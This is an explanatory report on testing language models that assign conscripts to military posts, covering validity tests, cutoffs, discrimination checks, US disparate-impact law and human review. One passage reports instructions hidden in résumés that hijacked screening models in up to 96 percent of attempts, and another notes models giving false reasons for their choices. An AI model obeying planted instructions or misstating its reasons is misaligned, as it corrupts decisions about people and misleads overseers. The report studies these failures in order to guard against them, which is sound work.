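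To predict who would drop out, the researchers chose a list of at most 30 rules, each with one condition, such as whether a man ran 2,800 metres in under 650 seconds. A more complex model predicted better, but they wanted one that people could read directly and whose reasons they could check. Slow runs, thick skin folds and a strong need for connectedness with other people were the best predictors of dropping out. People can also argue about each rule. Few would object to the running time, but an army might struggle to justify rejecting someone because he values close relationships.

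### Files with a known answer

An agency that buys a finished language model often has no outcome records to test it on. Published benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, don't make up for this. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) surveyed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents and found no benchmark that met all its criteria for government use and only one that reported both cost and fairness.

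Two public bodies have built their own benchmarks. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how the German state printer, Bundesdruckerei, tests models on ten German-language datasets. The paper compares 39 models at summarising documents, answering questions and extracting topics, and none was best at everything. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in Amsterdam that asked city officials what mattered to them and then compared more than 30 models on six criteria, including factual accuracy, social bias and whether a model admits what it doesn't know. The officials interviewed struggled to connect raw benchmark scores with their own work. Both projects can help an agency choose a model for summarising files, but neither tests whether a model can judge who is fit for a post.

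The agency therefore needs a test of its own, and Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, show how to make one without outcome records. They took 186 real job adverts and had a language model list the required and preferred qualifications in each. It then wrote a résumé that met exactly the required ones. To make a worse candidate they removed one, two or three of these qualifications, and to make a better one they added preferred qualifications. The better candidate in each pair has everything the other has and something more, so there is no reasonable case for choosing the other. They also made equal pairs by rewording a résumé without changing its qualifications and adding different signs of race or sex to the two versions. The model under test could choose a candidate or decline to choose. Castleman and colleagues defined two measures:

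- Criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model chose the better candidate ÷ all unequal pairs
- Discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model declined to choose ÷ all equal pairs

An agency needs to measure both criterion validity and discriminant validity, because a model that always declined would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The ranges in the table cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and the other by Gemini.

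| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification apart | Criterion validity, three qualifications apart | Discriminant validity, software jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73–0.84 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.90 |
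| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.96 |

Llama 3.3 70B seemed to do no better than chance when the candidates were one qualification apart, but 94 percent of its errors across the whole test were refusals to choose. Such refusals take staff time, since a person then has to read both files. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B made worse errors, choosing the weaker candidate in about two thirds of them. Gemma did well when candidates' qualifications were far apart but picked a winner in 63 percent of the equally qualified pairs. Models sometimes justified such choices with false reasons, such as better formatting when the two résumés looked much the same.

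Larger and newer models did better, and all the models tested are now more than a year old, so current ones would probably score higher. But the test is easier than the real task. Criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average when Castleman and colleagues used real résumés that people had posted anonymously online. Real candidates are also rarely so easy to rank. If one conscript marches further and another shoots better, the method gives no right answer to check the model's choice against. A good result is therefore necessary but doesn't prove that the model is valid.

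The invented agency could adapt the method to its own files. An experienced officer would take 200 old files and remove one relevant fact, such as a passed march test, from a copy of each. The model would choose which version better suits the infantry. If it got 180 right, its success rate on such pairs would be 90 percent, give or take about four points. The officer should make some of the changes in the interviewers' notes, because a model that reads test scores well may still miss a remark in a long paragraph.

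### How the question changes the answer

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same method on four newer models that anyone can download. They made 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, asked 15 experts to check the order of the candidates, and ran each résumé through each model 20 times. They also compared six ways of asking, from a yes-or-no question to a ranking of four candidates.

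Scores from 0 to 100 responded best to changes in qualifications, while yes-or-no answers could miss them. MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer an average score of 72 out of 100, which fell to 59.5 when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications. When they asked only whether to shortlist the engineer, the model answered yes every time, with or without those qualifications.

With checklists, all four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but they detected only between 26 percent (MiniMax-M3) and 87 percent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of missing required ones. This is a problem even in a cautious design where the model only extracts facts for a published rule to use, because the model may report a qualification that the file does not contain.

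All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's résumé came second, and two of them did so less than half the time when it came first. An agency that uses such comparisons should run each pair in both orders and send the file to an officer if the results differ.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) found much worse inconsistency when language models ranked homeless people in St. Louis for housing. The city's services use questionnaires to score each household's vulnerability. The study gave two models those answers from 1,584 households, had them compare households two at a time, and combined the results into rankings. It then measured agreement between rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. Agreement with the official scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

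This does not prove that the models were wrong. Critics say the main official score is biased and too simple, and for families and young people, neither that score nor the models' rankings did much better than chance at predicting whom caseworkers helped. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence against them. When the same model was run twice on the same data, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.03 to 0.48, and they can't both be right.

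Both models were very small because the records were confidential and had to stay on the researchers' own computers. A conscription agency may have the same constraint, although it can now run much stronger models on its own computers. The prompt mentioned need but left out the criteria behind the official scores, so the results depended on the models' own criteria for who should come first. An agency that writes "recommend the most suitable conscripts for infantry" is making the same mistake.

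### Setting the cutoff

An agency can still misread the scores of a model that ranks people well. Roy and colleagues calculated the cutoff score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no recommendations. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 would therefore count as a yes from the first two models and a no from the other two. Scores can also differ between versions of one company's model. In Webster's test, Gemini's slow version scored the weakest candidate nearly 30 points lower than the fast version did. If a supplier replaces the model and the agency keeps the old cutoff, different people will pass.

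The US military made a similar error with an aptitude test in the 1970s and took more than four years to correct it. In January 1976 all the services began using the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, or ASVAB, to decide who could enlist. To interpret a raw score, officials use a conversion table, known as norms, that shows how the score compares with those of a reference population, as the ASVAB Working Group's *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB)* (1980) explains. The new table was wrong, and low scorers came out 15 to 17 percentile points too high, according to CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*.

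The Navy had wanted to check the ASVAB against success in training schools before anyone relied on it. In November 1974 Rear Admiral E. J. Carroll proposed delaying the test until June 1976, but the Air Force and the Marine Corps wanted to keep to the schedule. The Navy was right to ask, but its check might have missed this error, because a test can rank recruits correctly while the table that converts their scores lets too many of them in. The Air Force's research laboratory later reviewed 172 studies and concluded that the ASVAB did predict who would succeed in technical training (AFHRL, 1990).

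Test scores indicated that the Marines had their brightest intake ever, but drill instructors thought the new recruits were very slow. Their general asked Bill Sims about this. Sims was an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy and Marines. *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination* (Angrist, 1993) reports that signs of the scoring error had appeared as early as April 1976, and that officials partly corrected the scoring table that September. In 1979 CNA showed that the scale was still too easy, but the Pentagon asked for more studies before adopting a correct one in October 1980. By then the services had taken in about 360,000 people whose true scores should have kept them out. Angrist cites an estimate that these were a quarter of all the men who enlisted in those years, and 41 percent of the black men. Congress later limited low scorers to 20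 percent of recruits, according to CNA.

### People who try to change the result

Sims also found that some recruiters were coaching applicants for the test. Language models give people new ways to cheat. Roy and colleagues hid instructions to the model in résumés, and up to about 96 percent of these attempts succeeded. The rate fell below 6 percent when the system clearly separated the résumé's text from the agency's instructions. Requests from staff who had no authority to change a decision succeeded about 65 percent of the time without clear permission rules and about 1 percent of the time with them. A conscription agency has particular reason to test for this, since an official might use the same method to keep a friend's son out of the infantry.

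Conscripts, unlike job applicants, may also want to be rejected. The ASVAB Working Group noted that during draft periods many young men tried to get low scores so that the army would not take them. A model that works well on job applicants' files may therefore fail on the files of people trying to avoid service. The invented agency could test this by adding a sentence about back pain, with no doctor's note, to 100 old files. If the model stopped recommending most of those conscripts for infantry, others could avoid infantry service by making the same unsupported claim.

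## Testing for discrimination

A model can measure fitness well overall and still treat one group worse than another. Suppose the invented agency's model has passed its validity tests and made its 5,000 infantry recommendations. The agency can compare how the two language groups fared. It can also change the signs of group membership in a file and see whether the recommendation changes. It should do both, because each test finds problems the other misses.

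### Comparing outcomes

A selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given outcome. The invented agency's model recommends infantry for 3,680 of the 16,000 majority conscripts (23 percent) and 1,320 of the 4,000 minority conscripts (33 percent). At the majority's rate, 920 minority conscripts would have received an infantry recommendation, 400 fewer than actually did.

To see whether luck could explain the gap, the agency compares it with its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if group membership made no difference. The overall infantry rate is 25 percent, so:

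Standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/16,000 + 1/4,000)) = 0.0077, or 0.77 of a percentage point

Chance produces a gap of more than two standard errors about once in 20 tries. This gap is about 13 standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

American enforcement agencies have used a rougher check since 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the rate of the group that does best. They wrote the rule with hiring in mind, where people want to be selected. Most conscripts would rather not be selected for infantry, so the agency has to decide which outcome to count, and the result depends on its choice:

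| Outcome counted | Majority rate | Minority rate | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any service except infantry | 77% | 67% | 0.87 | Pass |
| Infantry | 23% | 33% | 0.70 | Fail |

The four-fifths rule is usually applied to the favourable outcome, so the agency could truthfully report that its model passed. This hides almost any inequality in a rare burden. If an agency sent 2 percent of the majority and 10 percent of the minority to clear mines, minority conscripts would be five times as likely to get the job. The model would still pass, because 90 percent of the minority and 98 percent of the majority would be spared, a ratio of 0.92 against a threshold of 0.8. An honest report would give both rates, the gap in percentage points and the number of people affected.

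Small groups are harder to test. Suppose 200 conscripts come from one remote minority district and the model recommends infantry for 50 of them. That is 25 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the agency can't tell whether the model treats them like the majority or nearly as badly as the rest of the minority. Combining four years' intakes would cut the margin to about 3 points, if the model and its instructions stayed the same. An agency that checks 20 such groups should also expect about one of them to show a "significant" gap by chance.

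Equal infantry rates would not rule out discrimination either. If minority conscripts did better than the majority on the tests for signals roles, equal rates could mean that the model was underrating them.

### Changing only the name

A paired test gives the system two files that are identical except for a sign of group membership and compares the results. Economists first used this method on human employers. In an American experiment from the early 2000s, made-up résumés with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

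The invented agency takes 2,000 of its files and makes two versions of each, one with a typical majority name and one with a typical minority name. It then runs all 4,000 versions through the model, with these results:

| | Minority name: infantry | Minority name: other service |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority name: infantry** | 440 | 50 |
| **Majority name: other service** | 90 | 1,420 |

In 1,860 pairs the name made no difference. In 90 pairs only the minority version got infantry, and in 50 only the majority version did. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, shows whether those 140 pairs split more unevenly than luck would allow:

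McNemar's statistic = (|90 − 50| − 1)² ÷ (90 + 50) = 39² ÷ 140 = 10.9

If names didn't matter, the 140 pairs would split roughly 70 to 70, and the statistic would exceed 10.8 in only about 1 in 1,000 tests. The model is therefore almost certainly reacting to the names. The net gap is (90 − 50) ÷ 2,000, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

The 50 pairs that went the other way also matter, because even with a 70 to 70 split, 7 percent of recommendations would have depended on a name. The agency can measure how much of this is instability by adding control pairs, in which it swaps one majority name for another. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used such controls on software that ranks résumés by how closely their text resembles a job advert. When the sex or race suggested by a name was changed, nearly half of the résumés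 in the top five dropped out on average. But a few typing errors or lost line breaks sometimes changed the ranking about as much, so part of what looks like prejudice is sensitivity to small changes in the text generally.

The agency should use many names, because a model may react to one name for reasons unrelated to the group. If the agency makes several pairs from the same file, it should treat them as one cluster when calculating the margin of error, because their results are likely to be similar.

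### Why the two gaps differ

The names account for only a small part of the 10-point gap. If the 2,000 files are typical, a 2-point effect means that about 80 of the 400 minority conscripts were placed in the infantry because of their names. The other 320 were placed there because of something else in their files.

Some of the differences may be relevant to the work. For example, fewer minority conscripts may write the majority language well enough for signals, which leaves more of them for infantry. Other differences may come from the agency's examination, if conscripts who took a reasoning test in their second language scored below their ability. The rest may come from proxies, features that stand in for a protected trait such as ethnicity. A school in a minority village is a likely proxy. The paired test missed its effect because both versions of each file named the same school. To detect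 that effect, the agency can make a second set of pairs in which the school changes and the name stays the same.

The agency can't justify the 2 points, since the two versions of each file describe the same person, so it must remove this effect or stop using the model. It may be able to justify some of the other 8 points. To do so, it has to identify which facts in the files produce them, show that each is necessary for the post, and check whether another criterion would work as well with a smaller gap. Suppose the model keeps conscripts with weak written language out of signals, supply and driving. Signals operators have to write messages, but drivers hardly write, so the agency should drop the criterion for drivers. Some minority conscripts would then become drivers instead of infantry soldiers.

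Treatment can be unequal even when the paired gap is zero. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 made-up profiles of French freelancers against 16 projects. Each profile had a European male, European female or Arabic male first name. The names made little difference on average, but the model weighted qualifications differently for different groups. In the invented agency, a good march time might count for more in a majority file and a clean medical record for more in a minority file. To detect this, the agency has to change a qualification as well as the name and check whether the score moves by the same amount under both names.

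### What tests of language models have found

The largest paired test so far covers hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of made-up candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The candidates in a pair differed only in whether their names sounded Black or white, and the model answered yes or no to offering each one a phone interview.

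| Model | Released | Gap in favour of white-sounding names, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (could be chance) |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 443. This gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points a field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American firms. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, though two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women.

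Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models overshot at first and have since come closer to neutral. This is plausible, but the evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model. It would also be a poor reason for a conscription agency to worry less about bias. Developers have worked hard on racial and sex bias in America, which researchers test most often, but a language minority in a small country has probably had little of that attention.

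The gaps also depend on the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias with short, simple hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate. When the prompts also included details that a real employer would add, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its website, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. This gap vanished when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates.

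Gao and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and found a gap of only 0.37 points. The two teams used different résumés, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agency can't assume that a published figure for a model applies to its own use. It has to test the model with the exact instructions, file format and quota that it will use for real assignments. The quota matters because "choose the 5,000 best suited to infantry" is the kind of selective instruction that brought the bias back.

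Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of biased models and found no mention of race or sex. They also looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and found no mention of either there.

Summaries written by a model can also differ by race or sex, so an agency may not avoid discrimination by leaving the recommendation to an officer. Seshadri and colleagues had six models summarise résumés that differed only in signs of race or sex. They compared the summaries on measures such as reading ease, length and tone, after checking with personnel staff that these affected which summary people preferred. Up to 20 percent of their statistical comparisons showed a significant difference by race, against at most 3 percent by sex. This does not mean that one summary in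 five was unfair, but an officer who sees only one version of a summary cannot tell whether its tone would have been slightly warmer under another name.

### Whether models value lives unequally

Assigning conscripts means deciding who will face the most danger, so an agency might worry about a more basic bias, in which a model cares less about some people's lives. The best-known evidence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed models two outcomes at a time, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries, and asked which they preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B". From many such answers they calculated a score for each outcome, so that a larger difference between two scores meant a more consistent preference. They then fitted a curve for each country:

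U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are numbers fitted for that country. If two countries have the same a, but b is 2.3 × a lower for the second, one life in the first is worth ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o appeared to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both far above American lives.

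The main objection is that the method forces the model to choose even if it has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a study of how unstable models' cultural preferences are, reran the country comparisons with GPT-4o on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, unequal values appeared again. On a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair of countries. Indifference seems common. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their values, they did so between 48 and 100 percent of the time.

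The exchange rates also change with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of outcomes stayed much the same, and saving lives still ranked above receiving money. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and rankings within the category of human life were among the least stable.

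The study closest to a government decision points to a different bias. *Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old models, act as American immigration officers and choose between two applicants 10,000 times. The models based their choices mostly on applicants' work plans, but they also showed stereotypes about nationality and a preference for privileged groups.

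There is little reason to believe that a model places the same relative values on human lives in every task. That is only partly reassuring for conscription, because an agency with 5,000 infantry places has to choose between people. If the model must rank two conscripts it would otherwise call equal, slight leanings that a neutral option would hide can decide who goes. The agency can avoid this by letting the model report ties and drawing lots between the people it considers equal. Castleman and colleagues' test of whether models decline to choose between equal candidates would show whether a particular model can be trusted to report ties.

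### Reducing a gap

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate, but it works badly. Karvonen and Marks included one of four such instructions in every realistic prompt and still found discrimination. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Japan. Five models rated 60 Japanese-style résumés under male and female names, and the women scored 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale. An instruction in Japanese to ignore the candidate's name and sex made no meaningful difference.

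Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. However, the privacy software replaced each name with a marker meaning "private person", and GPT-4o's safety filter then unexpectedly blocked 42 percent of the requests. An agency should therefore test the privacy software together with the model.

Masking names leaves other details that can reveal a person's ethnicity or religion. The US Army's promotion software ignores names, but a conscript's file also contains a home village, a school, a first language and perhaps a remark about a religious holiday. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, some models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory.

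Outcomes can also remain unequal when names are hidden. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) masked the personal details in about 10,000 real applications and had nine language models score them. They counted a score at or above the model's median as selection. For eight of the nine models, the racial group with the lowest selection rate was selected at less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing product, and that product came out best, with a ratio of 0.96. The margins of error are also wide. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.77 plus or minus 0.07, so its true ratio could be above 0.80. Most importantly, because the test compared outcomes for real applicants, it can't show how much of the gap came from proxies for race and how much from differences in qualifications.

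Nearly everything about a person is connected to where they grew up, so deleting every proxy would leave almost nothing in the file. The agency should instead ask whether each item helps predict performance in the post. A school's name probably adds nothing once the file shows what the conscript can do, so the agency can remove it. It has to keep a score on a test of understanding spoken orders, although the score also reveals something about the conscript's language. The agency must still record each conscript's group separately, where the model can't access it, because it needs this record to run the outcome test.

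A more technical remedy alters the model's internal processing. A language model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks ran texts about Black and white people through a model, averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in which the numbers shift with race. They did the same for sex. Then, as the model read a résumé, their software moved its numbers along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

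This cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test and usually to under 1 point. It also worked on the college memberships, even though the researchers found the directions from texts that did not mention colleges. Most models' performance dropped only slightly, but one model lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. The method requires access to a model's internal settings, which suppliers of closed models don't give, so a conscription agency would have to use an open model. The agency would also need texts that signal membership of its own country's minority, and nobody has shown that the method works for a language group.

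An agency could also close the outcome gap by setting a different cutoff for each group. In the United States, Congress has forbidden this for employment tests since 1991. Employers also can't discard test results just because they show a gap. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded its firefighters' promotion exams because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The city needed strong evidence that the exams were unlawful, and it had none. Other countries may allow more. But a conscript from the majority group who is sent to the infantry to balance the figures also has a grievance, and removing a bad criterion is easier to defend to both groups.

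After any change, the agency should rerun the discrimination and validity tests, because a change that narrows the gap between groups can also make the model worse at identifying who is fit for a post.

### Disparate impact after the 2025 order

American law treats the two gaps differently. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a rule or tool burdens one group more than another without naming the group. The invented agency's 10-point gap would raise a question of disparate impact if the language groups are also ethnic groups. The 2-point gap looks more like disparate treatment, but a claimant usually has to prove intent, and nobody meant the model to react to names. Lack of intent would be a much weaker defence for an agency that had seen the test result and kept using the model.

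The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and aptitude tests for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claimant has to show that a particular practice causes a gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally good alternative that would cause a smaller gap. EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, and allows a practice that disadvantages a protected group only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

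On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to end the use of disparate impact as far as possible and tells federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

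An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the 1991 provisions are still law and people can still sue under them. But the agency that used to investigate their complaints for free no longer does, and collecting the statistics for such a case is expensive. The four-fifths rule is less secure, because it is the enforcement agencies' own guideline and they can withdraw it. A federal agency would be unwise to stop measuring its selection rates, because a later administration can start enforcing the law again and the agency would then have no records to defend its past decisions.

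This does little to help American soldiers, because Title VII covers only the civilian staff of the armed forces. They have to rely on the Constitution instead. In the leading case, from 1976, Black applicants had failed a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that the gap alone did not make the test unconstitutional, because the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination. A future draftee who could prove a gap like the invented agency's would face the same obstacle.

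### The Workday case

A major American lawsuit about AI in hiring shows that private claimants can pursue discrimination cases without the government. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools had discriminated against him on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He did not sue the employers that had rejected him. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

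In June 2026 Judge Lin refused another request to dismiss claims, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. State discrimination laws matter more since the executive order because they don't depend on federal enforcement.

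Workday is now trying to break up the group claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November. One opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says would "sweep in millions of applicants" at hundreds of employers. The other asks the judge to dissolve the age group. Workday argues that the case involves three different tools, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. If Workday succeeds, applicants would have to sue one at a time, which few could afford, and the rulings would not settle whether the tools discriminate.

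Workday also calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute. If the courts accept this, a government that buys a biased tool will have to answer for it alone, like any other employer. If they reject it, suppliers will have a strong reason to run paired tests themselves and show customers the results. A public body can already require such results in its contracts, though it would still have to repeat the tests on its own files.

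## Making human review a real decision

Even a carefully tested model will make some wrong recommendations. The hypothetical agency relies on the officers who sign the assignments to catch these errors, but a signature shows only who is responsible for a decision. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading the files leaves the same record as one who reads every file and agrees with the model each time.

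Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when they should check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it in aviation and AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that time pressure and complicated tasks make it worse, while having to answer to others for the result reduces it. A personnel office just before an intake faces both time pressure and a complicated task.

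### When the advice is biased

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased system. They asked 575 people in the United States, recruited online, to choose three of five candidates for a job in four minutes, and analyzed the 528 who gave usable answers. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had equally good résumés. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Each participant first chose without advice, then did three more rounds with AI recommendations designed to be neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers took the moderate level from tests of real language models. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

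| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Never for white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants favoured neither group. With biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, resisting slightly only when it was total. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, the chance of choosing mostly white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points when the advice never favoured white candidates.

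The participants were not personnel officers, and because the four candidates were equally good, following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. That partly excuses the participants, but it makes the result more worrying for an agency. An officer who reads one minority conscript's file and finds him fit for infantry has no reason to disagree with a model that recommends it. The officer could be right every time while the model recommends 33 percent of minority conscripts for infantry and 23 percent of majority conscripts. Only someone who compares all 20,000 recommendations can see the gap. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore splits oversight of a hiring system between a manager who judges each applicant, a technician who watches the system's overall performance, and compliance officers who decide whether a reported problem is one of fairness.

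Participants also chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15 percent), even though the software never recommended him. Wilson and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis because they had included him to check participants' attention. They had set the four-minute limit to match the pace of real résumé screening, so some real screeners probably make the same mistake.

### Professionals, soldiers and recruiters

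Experience in the job does not solve the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some worked alone, while others saw grades from a model that ignored sex and nationality or from one that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, but participants followed the discriminatory one as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory model favoured men.

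Even when the model's output clearly favored one applicant, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more in the experiment by always following the model. An agency therefore can't take frequent disagreement as proof that its reviewers are free of the model's bias.

Soldiers may be better than civilians at rejecting wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. On the easier tasks, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent. The advice was wrong only about half the time,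 and when it was wrong the rates were about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues think military training helps explain the difference but can't prove it. Experience of AI may also have played a part, because they tested the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time people had much more of it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while civilians hardly reacted. An agency should therefore show its reviewers how the model did in its tests, including the kinds of file on which it did badly.

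The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruiting. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works. For each vacancy a model suggested 100 candidates, and the recruiter could use the list or skip it. Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so that 1 means equal rates:

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
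|---|---|
| The model's top suggestions | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the list by recruiters who used it | 0.79 |
| Found by those recruiters in their own later searches | 0.88 |
| All candidates contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

The recruiters corrected part of the model's imbalance, and they corrected more of it when they looked more closely. The ratio was 0.65 among suggested candidates they only saw in the list and 0.74 among those whose CVs they opened. But recruiters chose when to use the list, so the advantage over working without it may partly reflect the kinds of job involved. The ratios also do not show whether the women and men were equally qualified.

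Jobindex's recruiters could search the whole database, which a signing officer usually cannot do. They looked at an average of 106 CVs for each vacancy and put together their own list instead of approving someone else's. A conscription agency could similarly let officers search the files of conscripts whom the model had passed over for a post. The US Army's staff could restore the officers its algorithm had missed only because they knew who else was eligible.

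### Six ways to strengthen review

The best-studied remedy is to make the officer decide before seeing the recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which this reduced over-reliance, although people preferred and trusted the designs that did not require it. At the invented agency, the software would show the model's choice only after the officer had read the file and entered a kind of service. If the two choices differed, the officer would reread the relevant pages before making a final decision. The agency would also have a record of how often officers gave up their own choice for the model's. An officer who does so nearly every time is probably entering the first thing that comes to mind. Since people dislike this procedure, the agency shouldn't make it optional.

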